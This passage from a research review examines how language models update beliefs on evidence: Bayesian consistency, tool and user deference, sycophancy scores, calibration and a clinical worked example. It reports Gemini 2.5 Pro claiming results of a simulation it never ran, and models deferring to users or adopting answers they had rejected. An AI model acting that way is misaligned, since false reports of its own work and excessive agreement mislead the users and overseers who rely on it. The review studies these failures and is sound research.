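Larger models had higher coefficients. Across all the models tested, the correlation between the coefficient and the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.91. But the coefficient doesn't measure conservatism, since a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a coefficient of 1. Every model's gradient was below 1, so they all moved too little on average. Given the web page about the Danube, a model with a gradient of 0.48 would raise a credence of 0.70 to about 0.85 instead of 0.93.

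Part of this shortfall may come from the measurement. The gradient was lower when the evidence sentence was less probable as text. A sentence's probability depends on its wording as well as on what it reports, and this adds noise to the expected update, which lowers the gradient. The team also tested only base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, with up to about 15 billion parameters. The trend with size is clear within that range, but it may not continue in much larger models or in chat assistants.

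A model can also do better by updating less than its own likelihoods require. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of having a model incorporate evidence and measured how far each update was from the Bayesian one, a distance they call the information processing gap. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others appeared to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better task performance than exact Bayesian computation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' own probabilities describe the world inaccurately.

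An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model assigns a positive kidney test a probability of 80% in ill patients and 5% in healthy ones, which implies a likelihood ratio of 16, when the true ratio is 4. Starting from 0.3, exact conditioning would take the model's credence to 0.87. If the credence moves only half as far in log-odds, it reaches 0.63, which is the correct posterior for that prior because the small update offsets the overestimated ratio. A gradient below 1 is an inconsistency, but correcting it without correcting the likelihoods could make the model's credences worse.

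### Consistency of stated percentages

Base models have to be tested through token probabilities, but a chat assistant can state its prior, likelihoods and posterior as percentages. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked six models for these numbers and compared each stated posterior with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the stated prior and likelihoods. The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it was socially acceptable, with evidence such as the country where the action took place.

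When the prompt mentioned nobody's opinion, the root mean square difference between a model's stated posterior and the one its own numbers implied under Bayes' rule ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. Claude Haiku 4.5 was at 0.27, about the same as the much smaller Phi-4. These inconsistencies are large. If the implied posterior is 0.63, an error of 0.27 would put the stated posterior at 0.36 or 0.90, which changes the answer at many thresholds.

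Atwell's team found little relation between model size and consistency, whereas Imran's team found a strong one. The studies used different models, questions and measures. A model whose updates are proportional to the evidence but too large will have a high correlation and a large error. Imran's team suggests this may explain why an earlier study by Fluri and others, which measured error, found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

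To elicit a conditional credence, it is safer to ask a model whether the probability of B would exceed a threshold if A were true than to ask whether it accepts a sentence of the form "If A, then B," such as "If the test is positive, the patient is ill." People's acceptance of such sentences depends on the probability of B given A and on whether A is relevant to B. For example, given that it rains in Rome tomorrow, the probability that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper is high, but few people would accept "If it rains in Rome tomorrow, the Danube is longer than the Dnieper." *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* compared models with people on these judgments. The models were also sensitive to both factors, though less consistently than people, and larger models didn't always match people better. A model may therefore reject a conditional even when its conditional credence is high.

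### Coin flips and other known posteriors

Simulated coin flips let researchers compare a model's updated credence with the correct posterior. If every possible bias of the coin is equally likely at first, the probability of heads on the next flip after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After eight heads in ten flips, it is 9/12, or 0.75.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed 100 coin flips to seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The coins landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. After each flip, they asked the model to predict the next one and read the token probabilities of the two options, averaging over both orders of the options to cancel any preference for a letter. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, and the larger models separated the three coins more clearly. But the smaller models' predictions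 often stayed too close to one half, while those of the larger models often went too far toward 0 or 1.

A small model's weak update might be reasonable if its prior favored nearly fair coins. For example, if its prior was equivalent to having seen 50 heads and 50 tails, its probability of heads after eight heads in ten flips should be only 58/110, or 0.53. A larger model's prediction is harder to justify when it goes well past the observed share of heads. A prior of this kind always keeps the prediction between one half and the observed share, so the larger model's prior would have to favor strongly biased coins.

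*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion. It found that models often start with a biased prior but then update broadly as Bayes' rule requires, and that their errors come mainly from the prior. A prior's influence shrinks as flips accumulate, so a biased prior can explain errors in the first few flips but is a less convincing explanation for the errors that Samanta and colleagues saw in long sequences. In their experiment, the smaller models' predictions also differed visibly depending on whether they received the same flips one per turn or all in a single prompt.

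New evidence should also change a model's credence in related claims. In a second task, the models saw 50 ratings by a user who belonged to one of four types, and had to predict the user's rating of another item. If a model has a credence of 0.9 that the user belongs to a type that likes the item with probability 0.8, and other users like it with probability 0.2, its prediction should be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The models saw only average ratings for each type, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions, so some gap was to be expected. Larger models got better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. A model may therefore correctly switch from no to yes on one claim without changing its answers to others that depend on it. A different benchmark with the same name, from *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*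 (2025), averages accuracy, efficiency in combining cues and Bayesian consistency into one score, so the score can't show which of the three a model lacks.

Evidence is harder to weigh when its meaning depends on someone else's behavior. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain elicited 1,084 beliefs about poker hands from Llama 3.1 70B. The beliefs were closer to a posterior based on the cards alone than to one that also used the opponent's actions. The difference was small but statistically clear.

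### What reasoning and code change

Most of these tests gave models no chance to calculate. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models against both standards, with and without a chance to calculate.

They first checked whether the models' probabilities were coherent before any evidence arrived. An incoherent agent is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she considers fair but that together lose money whatever happens. If she gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, she will pay $1.10 for two tickets that together return at most $1. They tested three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, on 30 sets of questions about future events. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule allowed a Dutch book on more than half of the sets. When they asked the same questions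 in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma.

A model can be consistent more easily within one conversation because it can read its earlier numbers and fit the new ones to them. This consistency is useful if the model will do all its work in one conversation, but it is weaker evidence of a stable credence. It also suggests that some of the inconsistency in Imran and colleagues' separate runs was there before the model saw the new evidence.

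Filbry and colleagues tested whether the model updated consistently using 20 Questions, in which it had to identify one of 40 animals. They calculated the correct update from the model's own judgments of how probable each reply was for each animal. They also tested whether the model agreed with a posterior that didn't depend on its own judgments. For this they built ProteinWorld, a set of invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave all the information needed to compute the posterior, namely the prior probabilities and the distributions behind every experiment.

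Without reasoning, all five open models in the test failed both tasks. Their probabilities diverged from the Bayesian ones within a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior in the simple version of ProteinWorld. Gemma 4 31B also stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions in the animal game.

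In a harder version, no formula gave the posterior, so the model had to estimate it by simulation. When it could not run code, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as necessary but either used crude approximations or reported the results of a simulation it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote and ran a suitable simulation and did about as well as the Bayesian program.

This is strong evidence that recent models can apply Bayes' rule accurately when they have room to calculate. It is weaker evidence of how well they update on ordinary evidence. ProteinWorld supplies every likelihood, whereas a model that reads a web page about rivers has to judge how probable such a page would be if its claim were false. A bad estimate of that probability gives a bad posterior, even if reasoning removes any errors of calculation.

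### When the evidence is someone else's answer

Often the new information is simply an answer from a calculator, a search tool or the user. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how this changes a model's distribution over answers. Let q be the model's distribution before it sees the supplied answer v, and p its distribution afterwards. For any other answer y, their equation is

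log(p(v)/p(y)) = w × log(q(v)/q(y)) + tilt.

The weight w equals 1 + a. The tilt is the push toward the supplied answer, and it depends on the source, the wording and other features of the case. Under Bayes' rule, w is 1 and the tilt is the log of the likelihood ratio.

In one of their examples, the problem is 4 × 28 + 15 and a calculator reports 137, although the right answer is 127. Suppose the model initially gives 127 a probability of 0.8 and 137 a probability of 0.1. Suppose also that the calculator is right 90% of the time, and that a tenth of its errors on this problem would be 137. The report is 0.9/(0.1 × 0.1) = 90 times as probable if 137 is right as if 127 is. Bayes' rule therefore turns odds of 8 to 1 against 137 into odds of about 11 to 1 in its favor. If the model gives its initial odds a weight of only 0.4, it treats them as 8^0.4, or about 2.3 to 1, and ends at about 39 to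 1 in favor of 137. If equally strong evidence had instead supported 127, the model would have been less sure of 127 than Bayes' rule requires, at about 207 to 1 instead of 720 to 1.

Kawada and Kellis estimated w on arithmetic problems for nine models from the Llama, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They showed each model different values for the same problem and measured how the final log-odds of the value against the right answer varied with the initial log-odds. The slope was between 0.20 and 0.65 for every model. It was similarly low, between 0.13 and 0.69, in a wider set of tests that included word problems, logical constraints and physics.

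Their benchmark slope of 1 assumes that the source's errors are unrelated to the model's. If the model expected the source to share its mistakes, a report of a tempting wrong answer should count for less than a report of an unlikely one, and the slope could be below 1 even for a perfect Bayesian. For example, the slope would be 0.5 if the source's probability of giving each wrong answer were proportional to the square root of the model's probability for that answer. Some of the shortfall might therefore be reasonable when the source is a person, who might make the same mistakes as the model.

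But this doesn't explain why the weight was lower for a tool than for a user in all nine models. A calculator's errors should resemble the model's less than a person's do, which would bring the weight for a tool closer to 1. Instead, the weight was between 0.30 and 0.85 when the value came in a user's sentence and between 0.00 and 0.44 when it came as a tool's output. It was 0.85 for the user and 0.44 for the tool in Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.60 and 0.00 in Gemma 4 E4B, whose initial odds therefore had no effect after a tool's output.

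The models also adopted wrong answers more often from a tool than from a user. Some extra trust is warranted, since calculators are usually better at arithmetic than people. That trust should affect the tilt, but it doesn't justify discarding the model's earlier credence. The trust also depends on what the text claims about the source. All nine models accepted a value more often when the user introduced it with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is", though the user could have typed either without using a calculator. The median difference was about 18 percentage points.

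These errors grow when several messages arrive. If the model multiplies its old log-odds by 0.4 each time, the original prior has a weight of only 0.16 after two messages. The later message also counts for more than the earlier one, whereas under Bayes' rule the order of two independent messages makes no difference. Kawada and Kellis report that sequential evidence produced the predicted order effects.

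A model that answers no to "Is this answer valid?" may still adopt the answer when a user or tool supplies it. In one set of problems, the model had to assign true or false to variables so that every stated condition held. The twelve models in the full study rejected many invalid assignments when asked only to check them. When a user or tool then supplied an assignment that the model had rejected, the model adopted it 93% to 100% of the time.

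### Telling evidence from deference

A user's opinion can be good evidence. For example, a doctor's view of a diagnosis should change the model's credence. To measure sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user, an experimenter therefore has to separate the change that the opinion warrants from any excess.

Atwell and colleagues measure deference by changing who holds the opinion. In one prompt, a person with a common first name believes an outcome will occur, and in the other, the user writes "I believe" instead. The opinion is the same, so they attribute the difference in the model's stated probabilities to deference. The table gives the average shifts in log-odds, calculated from single stated percentages.

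| Model | Shift from a third party's opinion | Further shift if the user holds it | A credence of 0.50 after the further shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

GPT-4o mini responded to the opinion mostly as it would to anyone's, while the two Llama models responded almost entirely because it was the user's. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, since the further shift for Llama 3.2 1B was only 0.35 when the team asked for five percentages instead of one. The comparison also assumes that the user knows no more than the third party. This is reasonable for these prompts, which don't describe either person, but would be wrong if the user were asking about her own conversation.

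Deferring to the user sometimes brings a model closer to the posterior implied by its own probabilities. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the user's opinion increased the error by 0.03 where the model had moved too far and reduced it by 0.09 where the model had moved too little. The overall change was close to zero. Atwell and colleagues regard the improvement as accidental, because the model would have made the same move without any reason to. However, they measure error on every prompt against a posterior that leaves out the user's opinion. If the opinion is evidence, as they argue, some of the movement they count as error is warranted.

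*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how much models defer to users in ordinary prose. Other language models wrote 32 prompts about each of 349 factual claims, with attitudes ranging from skeptical to convinced. Two judge models estimated the credence expressed in each prompt and in the tested model's reply. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds on the prompt's, calculated for each claim and then averaged across claims. A score of 28 means that if a prompt expressing a credence of 0.2 gets a reply expressing 0.5, a prompt expressing 0.8 gets a reply expressing about 0.68.

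The team tried to keep new evidence out of the prompts by choosing claims on which users were unlikely to know anything the model didn't, telling the prompt writers not to add evidence, and removing prompts in which either judge found some. Among the flagship models current in August 2026, scores on conversational prompts ran from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. When the user gave the model a task that assumed the claim was true, scores rose to between 17 and 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19. The team kept only tasks for which an accurate answer clearly mattered, so that a model wouldn't be penalized for helping with, say, a piece of fiction.

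The ranking of models is more reliable than the scores. Every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on conversational prompts written by GPT-5.4 mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, a large difference given that the highest flagship score was 28. When each writer's prompts were scored separately, no statistically significant difference between models reversed in conversation, and only one of 124 did when the user assigned a task. A low positive score also doesn't prove sycophancy, because even an uninformed user's opinion may carry a little evidence. But on well-studied factual questions, that evidence can hardly justify a score of 28.

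Samanta and colleagues found a related effect without changing the user's opinion. Models judged who was in the wrong in a social conflict, either while talking with a simulated user involved in it or while only observing the evidence. They favored the user more when they took part in the conversation. This comparison is a useful control because the evidence was the same in both conditions.

### Changes that the model could have predicted

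Confirmation bias is a tendency to move further toward what one already believes. One way to detect it uses the martingale property from the last section, that a coherent agent can't expect her credence to rise or fall on average. If an experimenter can predict from a model's present credence whether that credence will rise or fall next, the model isn't using all the information available to it.

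*Martingale Score* (2025), by Zhonghao He, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, applies this idea to models that reason about a question. The score is the slope of a line, fitted across many questions, that predicts the change in a model's credence from its starting credence. The slope should be zero. If it were 0.1, and credences that started at 0.5 did not change on average, a model that started at 0.8 would end at 0.83 on average, and one that started at 0.2 would end at 0.17. The study found positive slopes across many models and settings in forecasting, questions of value and reviews of academic papers. The score also predicted accuracy where the right answers were known.

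The test doesn't require knowing the right answers or judging how strong any piece of evidence was. But the pattern appears only over many questions, so a single change from no to yes can't show confirmation bias.

A positive slope can also come from underconfidence. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.7 to claims of which 90% are true, and is then shown evidence that supports each true claim with probability 0.8 and each false one with probability 0.2. If it conditions perfectly, its credence moves to 0.90 after supporting evidence and to 0.37 after opposing evidence. These would average 0.70 if 70% of the claims were true, but because 90% are, they average 0.76. Similarly, the average credence for claims that started at 0.3, of which 10% are true, would fall to 0.24. The slope would be positive although every update was correct. An experimenter can distinguish underconfidence from faulty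 updating by checking whether the initial credences were calibrated, or by comparing each update with the one implied by the model's own likelihoods.

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested models with passages that differed in how informative and reliable they were. Models became more confident when they received true and relevant evidence, as they should. They followed Bayesian expectations less well with other kinds of evidence, and their answers were sometimes wrong even when they were highly confident after strong evidence. A test that supplies only true and relevant evidence can make a model's updating look better than it is.

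### Whether different outputs give the same picture

The studies read their models' beliefs in different ways, which limits how far one can combine their numbers.

| Study | Output | Standard of comparison | Main departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imran and colleagues | Token probabilities | The model's own likelihoods | Moves too little |
| Samanta and colleagues, coin task | Token probabilities | Known posterior | Small models move too little, large ones often too far |
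| Kawada and Kellis | Token probabilities and adopted answers | Bayesian weight of 1 on the prior | Gives the prior too little weight |
| Filbry and colleagues | Probabilities over a list of hypotheses | The model's own likelihoods, or a known posterior | Large errors without reasoning, small ones with it |
| Atwell and colleagues | Stated percentages | The model's own stated numbers | Large errors, and extra movement toward the user |
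| Botas and colleagues | Credence that judges read from prose | No response to the user's attitude | Follows the user, to very different degrees |

Studies that use token probabilities disagree about whether models update too little or too much, so the choice of output can't be the only cause of the differences. The standard of comparison also matters, because a model that overestimates the strength of evidence could update less than its own likelihoods require and still overshoot the correct posterior. When the prior and the evidence favor opposite answers, giving the prior too little weight also looks like an overreaction to the evidence.

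Kawada and Kellis compare probabilities with discrete answers most directly. The models printed the supplied value in 78% to 100% of trials when its token probability was above one half, and in 2% to 7% when it was below. The weights estimated from the printed answers ranked the models similarly to the weights estimated from the probabilities, but were mostly smaller. Printed answers can therefore show which models neglect their priors most, but they give poor estimates of the weight itself.

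None of the studies in the table used the same threshold questions before and after new evidence. Their results suggest that such an experiment should include claims with high and low priors, because giving the prior a low weight has little effect when the prior is near one half. The experiment should also present the same evidence as a tool's output, a third party's view and the user's own opinion, and run each case with and without reasoning.

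## Obtaining calibrated beliefs after new evidence

Conditioning keeps credences calibrated if the prior is calibrated and the likelihood ratio is right for the cases at hand. Take all the patients to whom a model gives a credence of c before a test, and suppose that a share c of them are in fact ill. If the test is positive for a share a of the ill ones and a share b of the healthy ones, the share of ill patients among those who test positive is

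ca / (ca + (1 − c)b).

After a positive result, the update from Bayes' rule depends only on the likelihood ratio a/b, where a is the probability of a positive result if the claim is true and b is the probability if it is false. If the correct values are 80% and 20%, a model that estimates them at 40% and 10% still makes the same update, because both ratios are 4. After a negative result, its update is too small, because its ratio is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, instead of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

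If the prior odds are half what they should be, the posterior odds will be too. An error in the likelihood ratio is harder to notice, because the published figures for a test are averages. Suppose a test is positive for 80% of all ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, but detects only 60% of mild cases. If the patients given a credence of 0.3 of being ill have only the mild form when they are ill, the likelihood ratio for them is 3. Conditioning with the published ratio of 4 gives a credence of 0.63, but only 56% of those who test positive are ill.

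### Counting the same report twice

A common error in the likelihood ratio is counting one piece of evidence twice. With a prior of 0.3, a positive test result with a likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 12:7, or a credence of 0.63. If a program then reads a letter that mentions the same test and multiplies by 4 again, the odds rise to 48:7 and the credence to 0.87. Counting the result five times would give a credence of 0.998.

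The right ratio for the letter compares how probable the letter is if the patient is ill with how probable it is if she is healthy, given in both cases that the report was positive. If the letter merely copies the report, this ratio is 1. Suppose instead that a second laboratory copies the first result half the time and otherwise runs its own test. After a positive first report, it reports a positive for 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of ill patients and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of healthy ones. The ratio for its report is therefore 1.5, which raises the credence from 0.63 to 0.72.

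A cruder remedy, called tempering, multiplies the logarithm of every likelihood ratio by a number α below 1. For two reports with a ratio of 4 each, α should be 0.5 if the second is a copy of the first, about 0.65 if it comes from the laboratory that copies half the time, and 1 if the two tests are independent. No single value suits all three cases, so tempering can correct the average strength of the evidence and still leave individual credences wrong.

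Evidence can also be counted twice if the prior already reflects it. This may happen if a user asks for the model's prior in a conversation that already contains the report, or if the model learned of the report in training.

### Correcting before or after the update

Suppose a model states a credence of 0.9, and we then receive evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose also that a temperature correction fitted on labelled claims halves the model's log-odds. If we correct before updating, the correction reduces the odds from 9 to 3, and the evidence raises them to 12, for a credence of 0.92. If we correct after updating, the evidence raises the odds from 9 to 36, and the correction reduces them to 6, for a credence of 0.86.

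Correcting after the update halves the weight of both the prior and the evidence. This is a mistake if the ratio of 4 came from reliable counts, but it is right if the model supplied the ratio and exaggerates evidence as much as priors, so that the true ratio is 2.

Claims without evidence can't settle which order is better, because the two agree when the likelihood ratio is 1. We need labelled cases in which evidence arrived, with a record of the credence before it and the ratio used. One could collect cases near 0.9 with a ratio near 4 and see whether 92% or 86% of them are true, but it would take about 450 to put each figure two standard errors from the midpoint. It is more efficient to use cases with all sorts of priors and ratios, and fit

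log-odds of truth = a + b × (stated log-odds before the evidence) + k × log(likelihood ratio).

Correcting first is right if a is 0, b is 0.5 and k is 1. Correcting last is right if b and k are both 0.5. If another pair of weights fits the data better, one should use that pair.

When the model itself reads the evidence and gives a new number, there is no separate ratio to preserve. The correction then has to be applied last, and it should be fitted on cases that contained evidence. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) describes this problem in systems that fetch documents before answering. The documents changed how confidence related to correctness, but the system kept using a correction fitted before it had fetched any, which could lower high confidence too far.

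A different remedy is to train the model's confidence on many states of the evidence. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) call a model evidence-state calibrated if, in every such state, its confidence before answering matches its chance of answering correctly. Their method, SuffiCE, fine-tunes the confidence read from the model's token probabilities to match how often the model answers correctly from each state. They report that the trained confidence matches the success rate and depends on which evidence is present as well as how much. Like P(IK), this confidence concerns the model's own answer, so using it for a claim supplied by the user would require separate training.

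### Three ways to get the new credence

The simplest procedure is to add the evidence to the prompt and ask the question again. Nobody has to state a likelihood, and the model may notice when sources overlap, such as a letter and a report that describe the same test. But the answer doesn't show how much weight the model gave each source, and models weight evidence from tools and users differently.

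A user can instead elicit the prior and the likelihoods and compute the posterior outside the model. She can then inspect or replace each input. This is the main advantage over letting the model calculate, because Filbry and colleagues found that recent models can do such arithmetic accurately when they reason or run code. The drawback is that someone has to supply a likelihood for a piece of text, such as a news article.

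The model can also keep a written belief state and revise it as evidence arrives. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting agent that does this. After each search, the agent rewrites its probability, its confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions, then chooses its next search. The model produces the new probability directly, without applying Bayes' rule.

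Murphy compared this written update with explicit Bayesian ones by replaying the same search results through each. The test used 80 past questions from ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions drawn from prediction markets and from data such as share prices and temperatures. Some had several resolution dates, which gave 154 outcomes. For the explicit updates, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the answer were yes, and in a separate call how typical it would be if the answer were no. The likelihood ratio was

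(rating if yes + 0.5) / (rating if no + 0.5),

so ratings of 8 and 3 gave 8.5/3.5, or about 2.4. Murphy also tried asking for the logarithm of the ratio directly, but the replies were inflated and often had the wrong sign.

The table gives the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √(average Brier score)). Higher is better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 50. For each explicit method, α is the value that worked best on these questions.

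| Method | α | Brier Index | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written belief state | none | 70.38 | 0.083 |
| Explicit, from summaries of the results, given earlier summaries and the written evidence | 0.35 | 65.73 | 0.103 |
| Explicit, from full results, given the search query and the written evidence | 0.35 | 64.93 | 0.097 |
| Explicit, from full results alone | 0.05 | 63.11 | 0.114 |
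| Prior only (market price or 0.5) | 0 | 63.08 | 0.117 |

The written update had an average Brier score of about 0.088, compared with 0.117 for the best explicit method and 0.136 for the prior. With ratings of each result alone, the best policy was to ignore the evidence almost completely. Murphy chose α on the same questions used for scoring, which favors the explicit methods, so their disadvantage could be larger on new questions, though 80 questions is a small sample.

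This is stronger evidence against these likelihoods than against Bayes' rule. Ratings of typicality are not probabilities, and their scale limits any likelihood ratio to 10.5/0.5 = 21, which tempering with an exponent of 0.35 reduces to 2.9. Even a search result that settled the question could then raise a credence of 0.5 only to 0.74. A laboratory test with known error rates avoids both problems, so I would expect the outside calculation to do better there.

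With a written update, the model can reinterpret earlier evidence, which the explicit formula doesn't allow. In one of Murphy's examples, the question was whether the WorldAtlas website would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the probability fell from 0.5 to 0.05 after the first search, then rose to 0.65 when the agent found that the US president had ordered the change and Google Maps had adopted it. It stayed there through several inconclusive searches. At the last step it dropped to 0.28 without any new search result, because the model put together earlier signs that the site used fixed map images, which take years to update. The outcome was no, so the reinterpretation improved the forecast. But the written probability was unstable. The move from 0.05 to 0.65 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 35, and the average forecast over five runs was 0.57.

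Murphy also ran the agent without a belief state, leaving all its search results in the prompt, which is close to asking afresh. On 400 questions, the belief state improved the Brier Index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro (95% interval 1.95 to 4.25) and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference for GPT-5.4 (−0.4). Each agent chose its own searches, so the gain may come partly from better searches. On a further 100 questions, keeping only the latest belief state and search result did not clearly hurt performance, so the belief state's written summary may preserve most of the useful information.

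### Training models to update

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to imitate a program that updates its credences by Bayes' rule. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommended one of three flights to a simulated user. The user then revealed her own choice, from which the assistant could infer how much she cared about departure time, duration, stops and price. The Bayesian program started with equal credence in each of 624 possible sets of preferences, updated these credences after every choice, and recommended the flight that was best according to its current credences.

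Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each model on the program's recommendations, which were often wrong in early rounds, and another on the user's actual choices. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations. The hotel and shopping columns show the results after the last round for models trained only on flights.

| Model and training | Flights, round 1 | Flights, round 5 | Hotels | Web shopping |
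|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, right answers | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bayesian | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 36 | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| Llama 3 8B, right answers | 48 | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B, Bayesian | 57 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 37 | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, right answers | 43 | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Bayesian | 55 | 68 | 59 | 69 |
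| Bayesian program | 58 | 81 | | |

Training the model to imitate the Bayesian program's guesses worked better than training it on the right answers. This may be because each guess depends only on evidence the model has also seen, while the right answer depends on preferences that nobody could yet infer. The transfer to shopping is more impressive, because the products were described in free text and the space of possible preferences was too large for the Bayesian program.

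Qiu and colleagues then replaced the simulated users with 500 people, whose choices did not always fit their stated preferences. The Bayesian-trained models did better with them than the Bayesian program did. The program assumed that users always choose the flight they value most, so its likelihoods were wrong for real people, and exact conditioning could not correct them.

The team also asked the models to state their beliefs about a user's preferences, then used a separate program to compute a recommendation from those beliefs. This generally worked better than asking the models for a recommendation directly. The models still did the updating, so the result doesn't conflict with Murphy's.

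Correct recommendations don't show that the beliefs behind them are calibrated. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the same trained models, mainly Gemma, in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. The Bayesian-trained version matched the program's recommendation 84% of the time, and the version trained on right answers matched it 69% of the time. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either. They could recover beliefs about each preference by probing the models' internal activity, and the Bayesian-trained version's beliefs were closer to the program's.

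To test whether the models used these beliefs, they then implanted the activity pattern of, for example, a strong preference for low prices. They scored how well the recommendation changed or stayed the same when it should. The Bayesian-trained version scored 77%, while the other scored 52%, close to chance. Computing recommendations outside the model from the recovered beliefs raised agreement with the program from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-trained version, and from 69% to 78% for the other. So the Bayesian-trained version made nearly full use of its beliefs, and its remaining errors came mostly from errors in the beliefs.

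The Bayesian-trained Gemma gave its chosen flight an average probability of 0.74, close to its 76% accuracy in the table. The Bayesian program's average was only 0.46, but this difference is not good evidence that Gemma was overconfident. The 0.46 comes from a formula that turns differences in expected value into choice probabilities, and the program's top choice was right 81% of the time. The version of Gemma trained on right answers does seem overconfident, since it gave its choice 0.72 on average but was right only 61% of the time. However, matching averages are weak evidence of calibration, and Tsvilodub and colleagues examined only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had learned a single task.

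Better beliefs also don't guarantee better decisions. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on constructed tasks using tables of data, weather forecasts and clinical notes. Rewarding accurate stated probabilities improved those probabilities, but improved threshold decisions much less when the model made them in a separate conversation. Rewarding only the decisions improved them much more than the stated probabilities. Splitting the training between the two improved both, and on the tables the gains extended to thresholds between the trained values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The rewards used exact posteriors, which are rarely available outside such tasks.

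### A complete case

Suppose a clinic wants a program to decide which patients to refer to a kidney specialist. The clinic considers an unnecessary referral as bad as a missed case, so the threshold for referral is a probability of 0.5. The numbers are again invented.

To measure the model's prior, the program gives it a patient's profile without her test result and asks four yes or no questions. Each asks whether the model's credence is above a threshold, and each answer halves the range where the credence could lie. The model says no at 0.5 and 0.25, yes at 0.125 and no at 0.1875, so its credence lies between 0.125 and 0.1875, with a midpoint of 0.156. Because this procedure would produce a number even if the model ignored the thresholds, the program also asks about a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning, for which the model should say yes at 0.05 and no at 0.2.

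Halving the model's log-odds gives the best score on 1,000 patients with known diagnoses. This correction moves 0.156 to 0.30, and the ends of the range to 0.27 and 0.32. The 1,000 patients must all have taken the test, with the results hidden from the model. Doctors order the test mostly for people they are worried about, so the order is evidence of illness. A correction fitted on all the clinic's patients might give 0.30 to a group of tested patients of whom 45% are ill. Checking the correction on a second set of tested patients would reveal this error before anyone looked at a test result.

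**The evidence.** The laboratory reports a positive result, and a letter from the family doctor mentions a positive test. The clinic's records show that the laboratory reports a positive for 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, so the report has a likelihood ratio of 4. The letter describes the same test, so it has a ratio of 1. If the model judges the evidence itself, the program can check for double counting by showing the model the report alone and then both documents. From its uncorrected prior of 0.156, the model should reach 0.43 in both cases. If it counted the letter as a second test, it would reach 0.75, and its answer at a threshold of 0.6 would change from no to yes.

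The positive report raises the corrected credence from 0.30 to 0.63, with a range of 0.60 to 0.66. Correcting after the update instead would give 0.46, which is below the referral threshold rather than above it.

Because 0.63 is above 0.5, the program refers the patient. If the model made the decision itself, errors could come from its belief or its decision, which Sun and colleagues measure separately. Suppose either mistake has a loss of 1 and the true probability is 0.63. Not referring then has an average loss 0.26 higher than referring. If the model states 0.63 but doesn't refer, all of this extra loss comes from the decision. If it states 0.46 and doesn't refer, all of it comes from the belief. If it states 0.46 but refers anyway, the two errors cancel, and a check of decisions alone would miss both.

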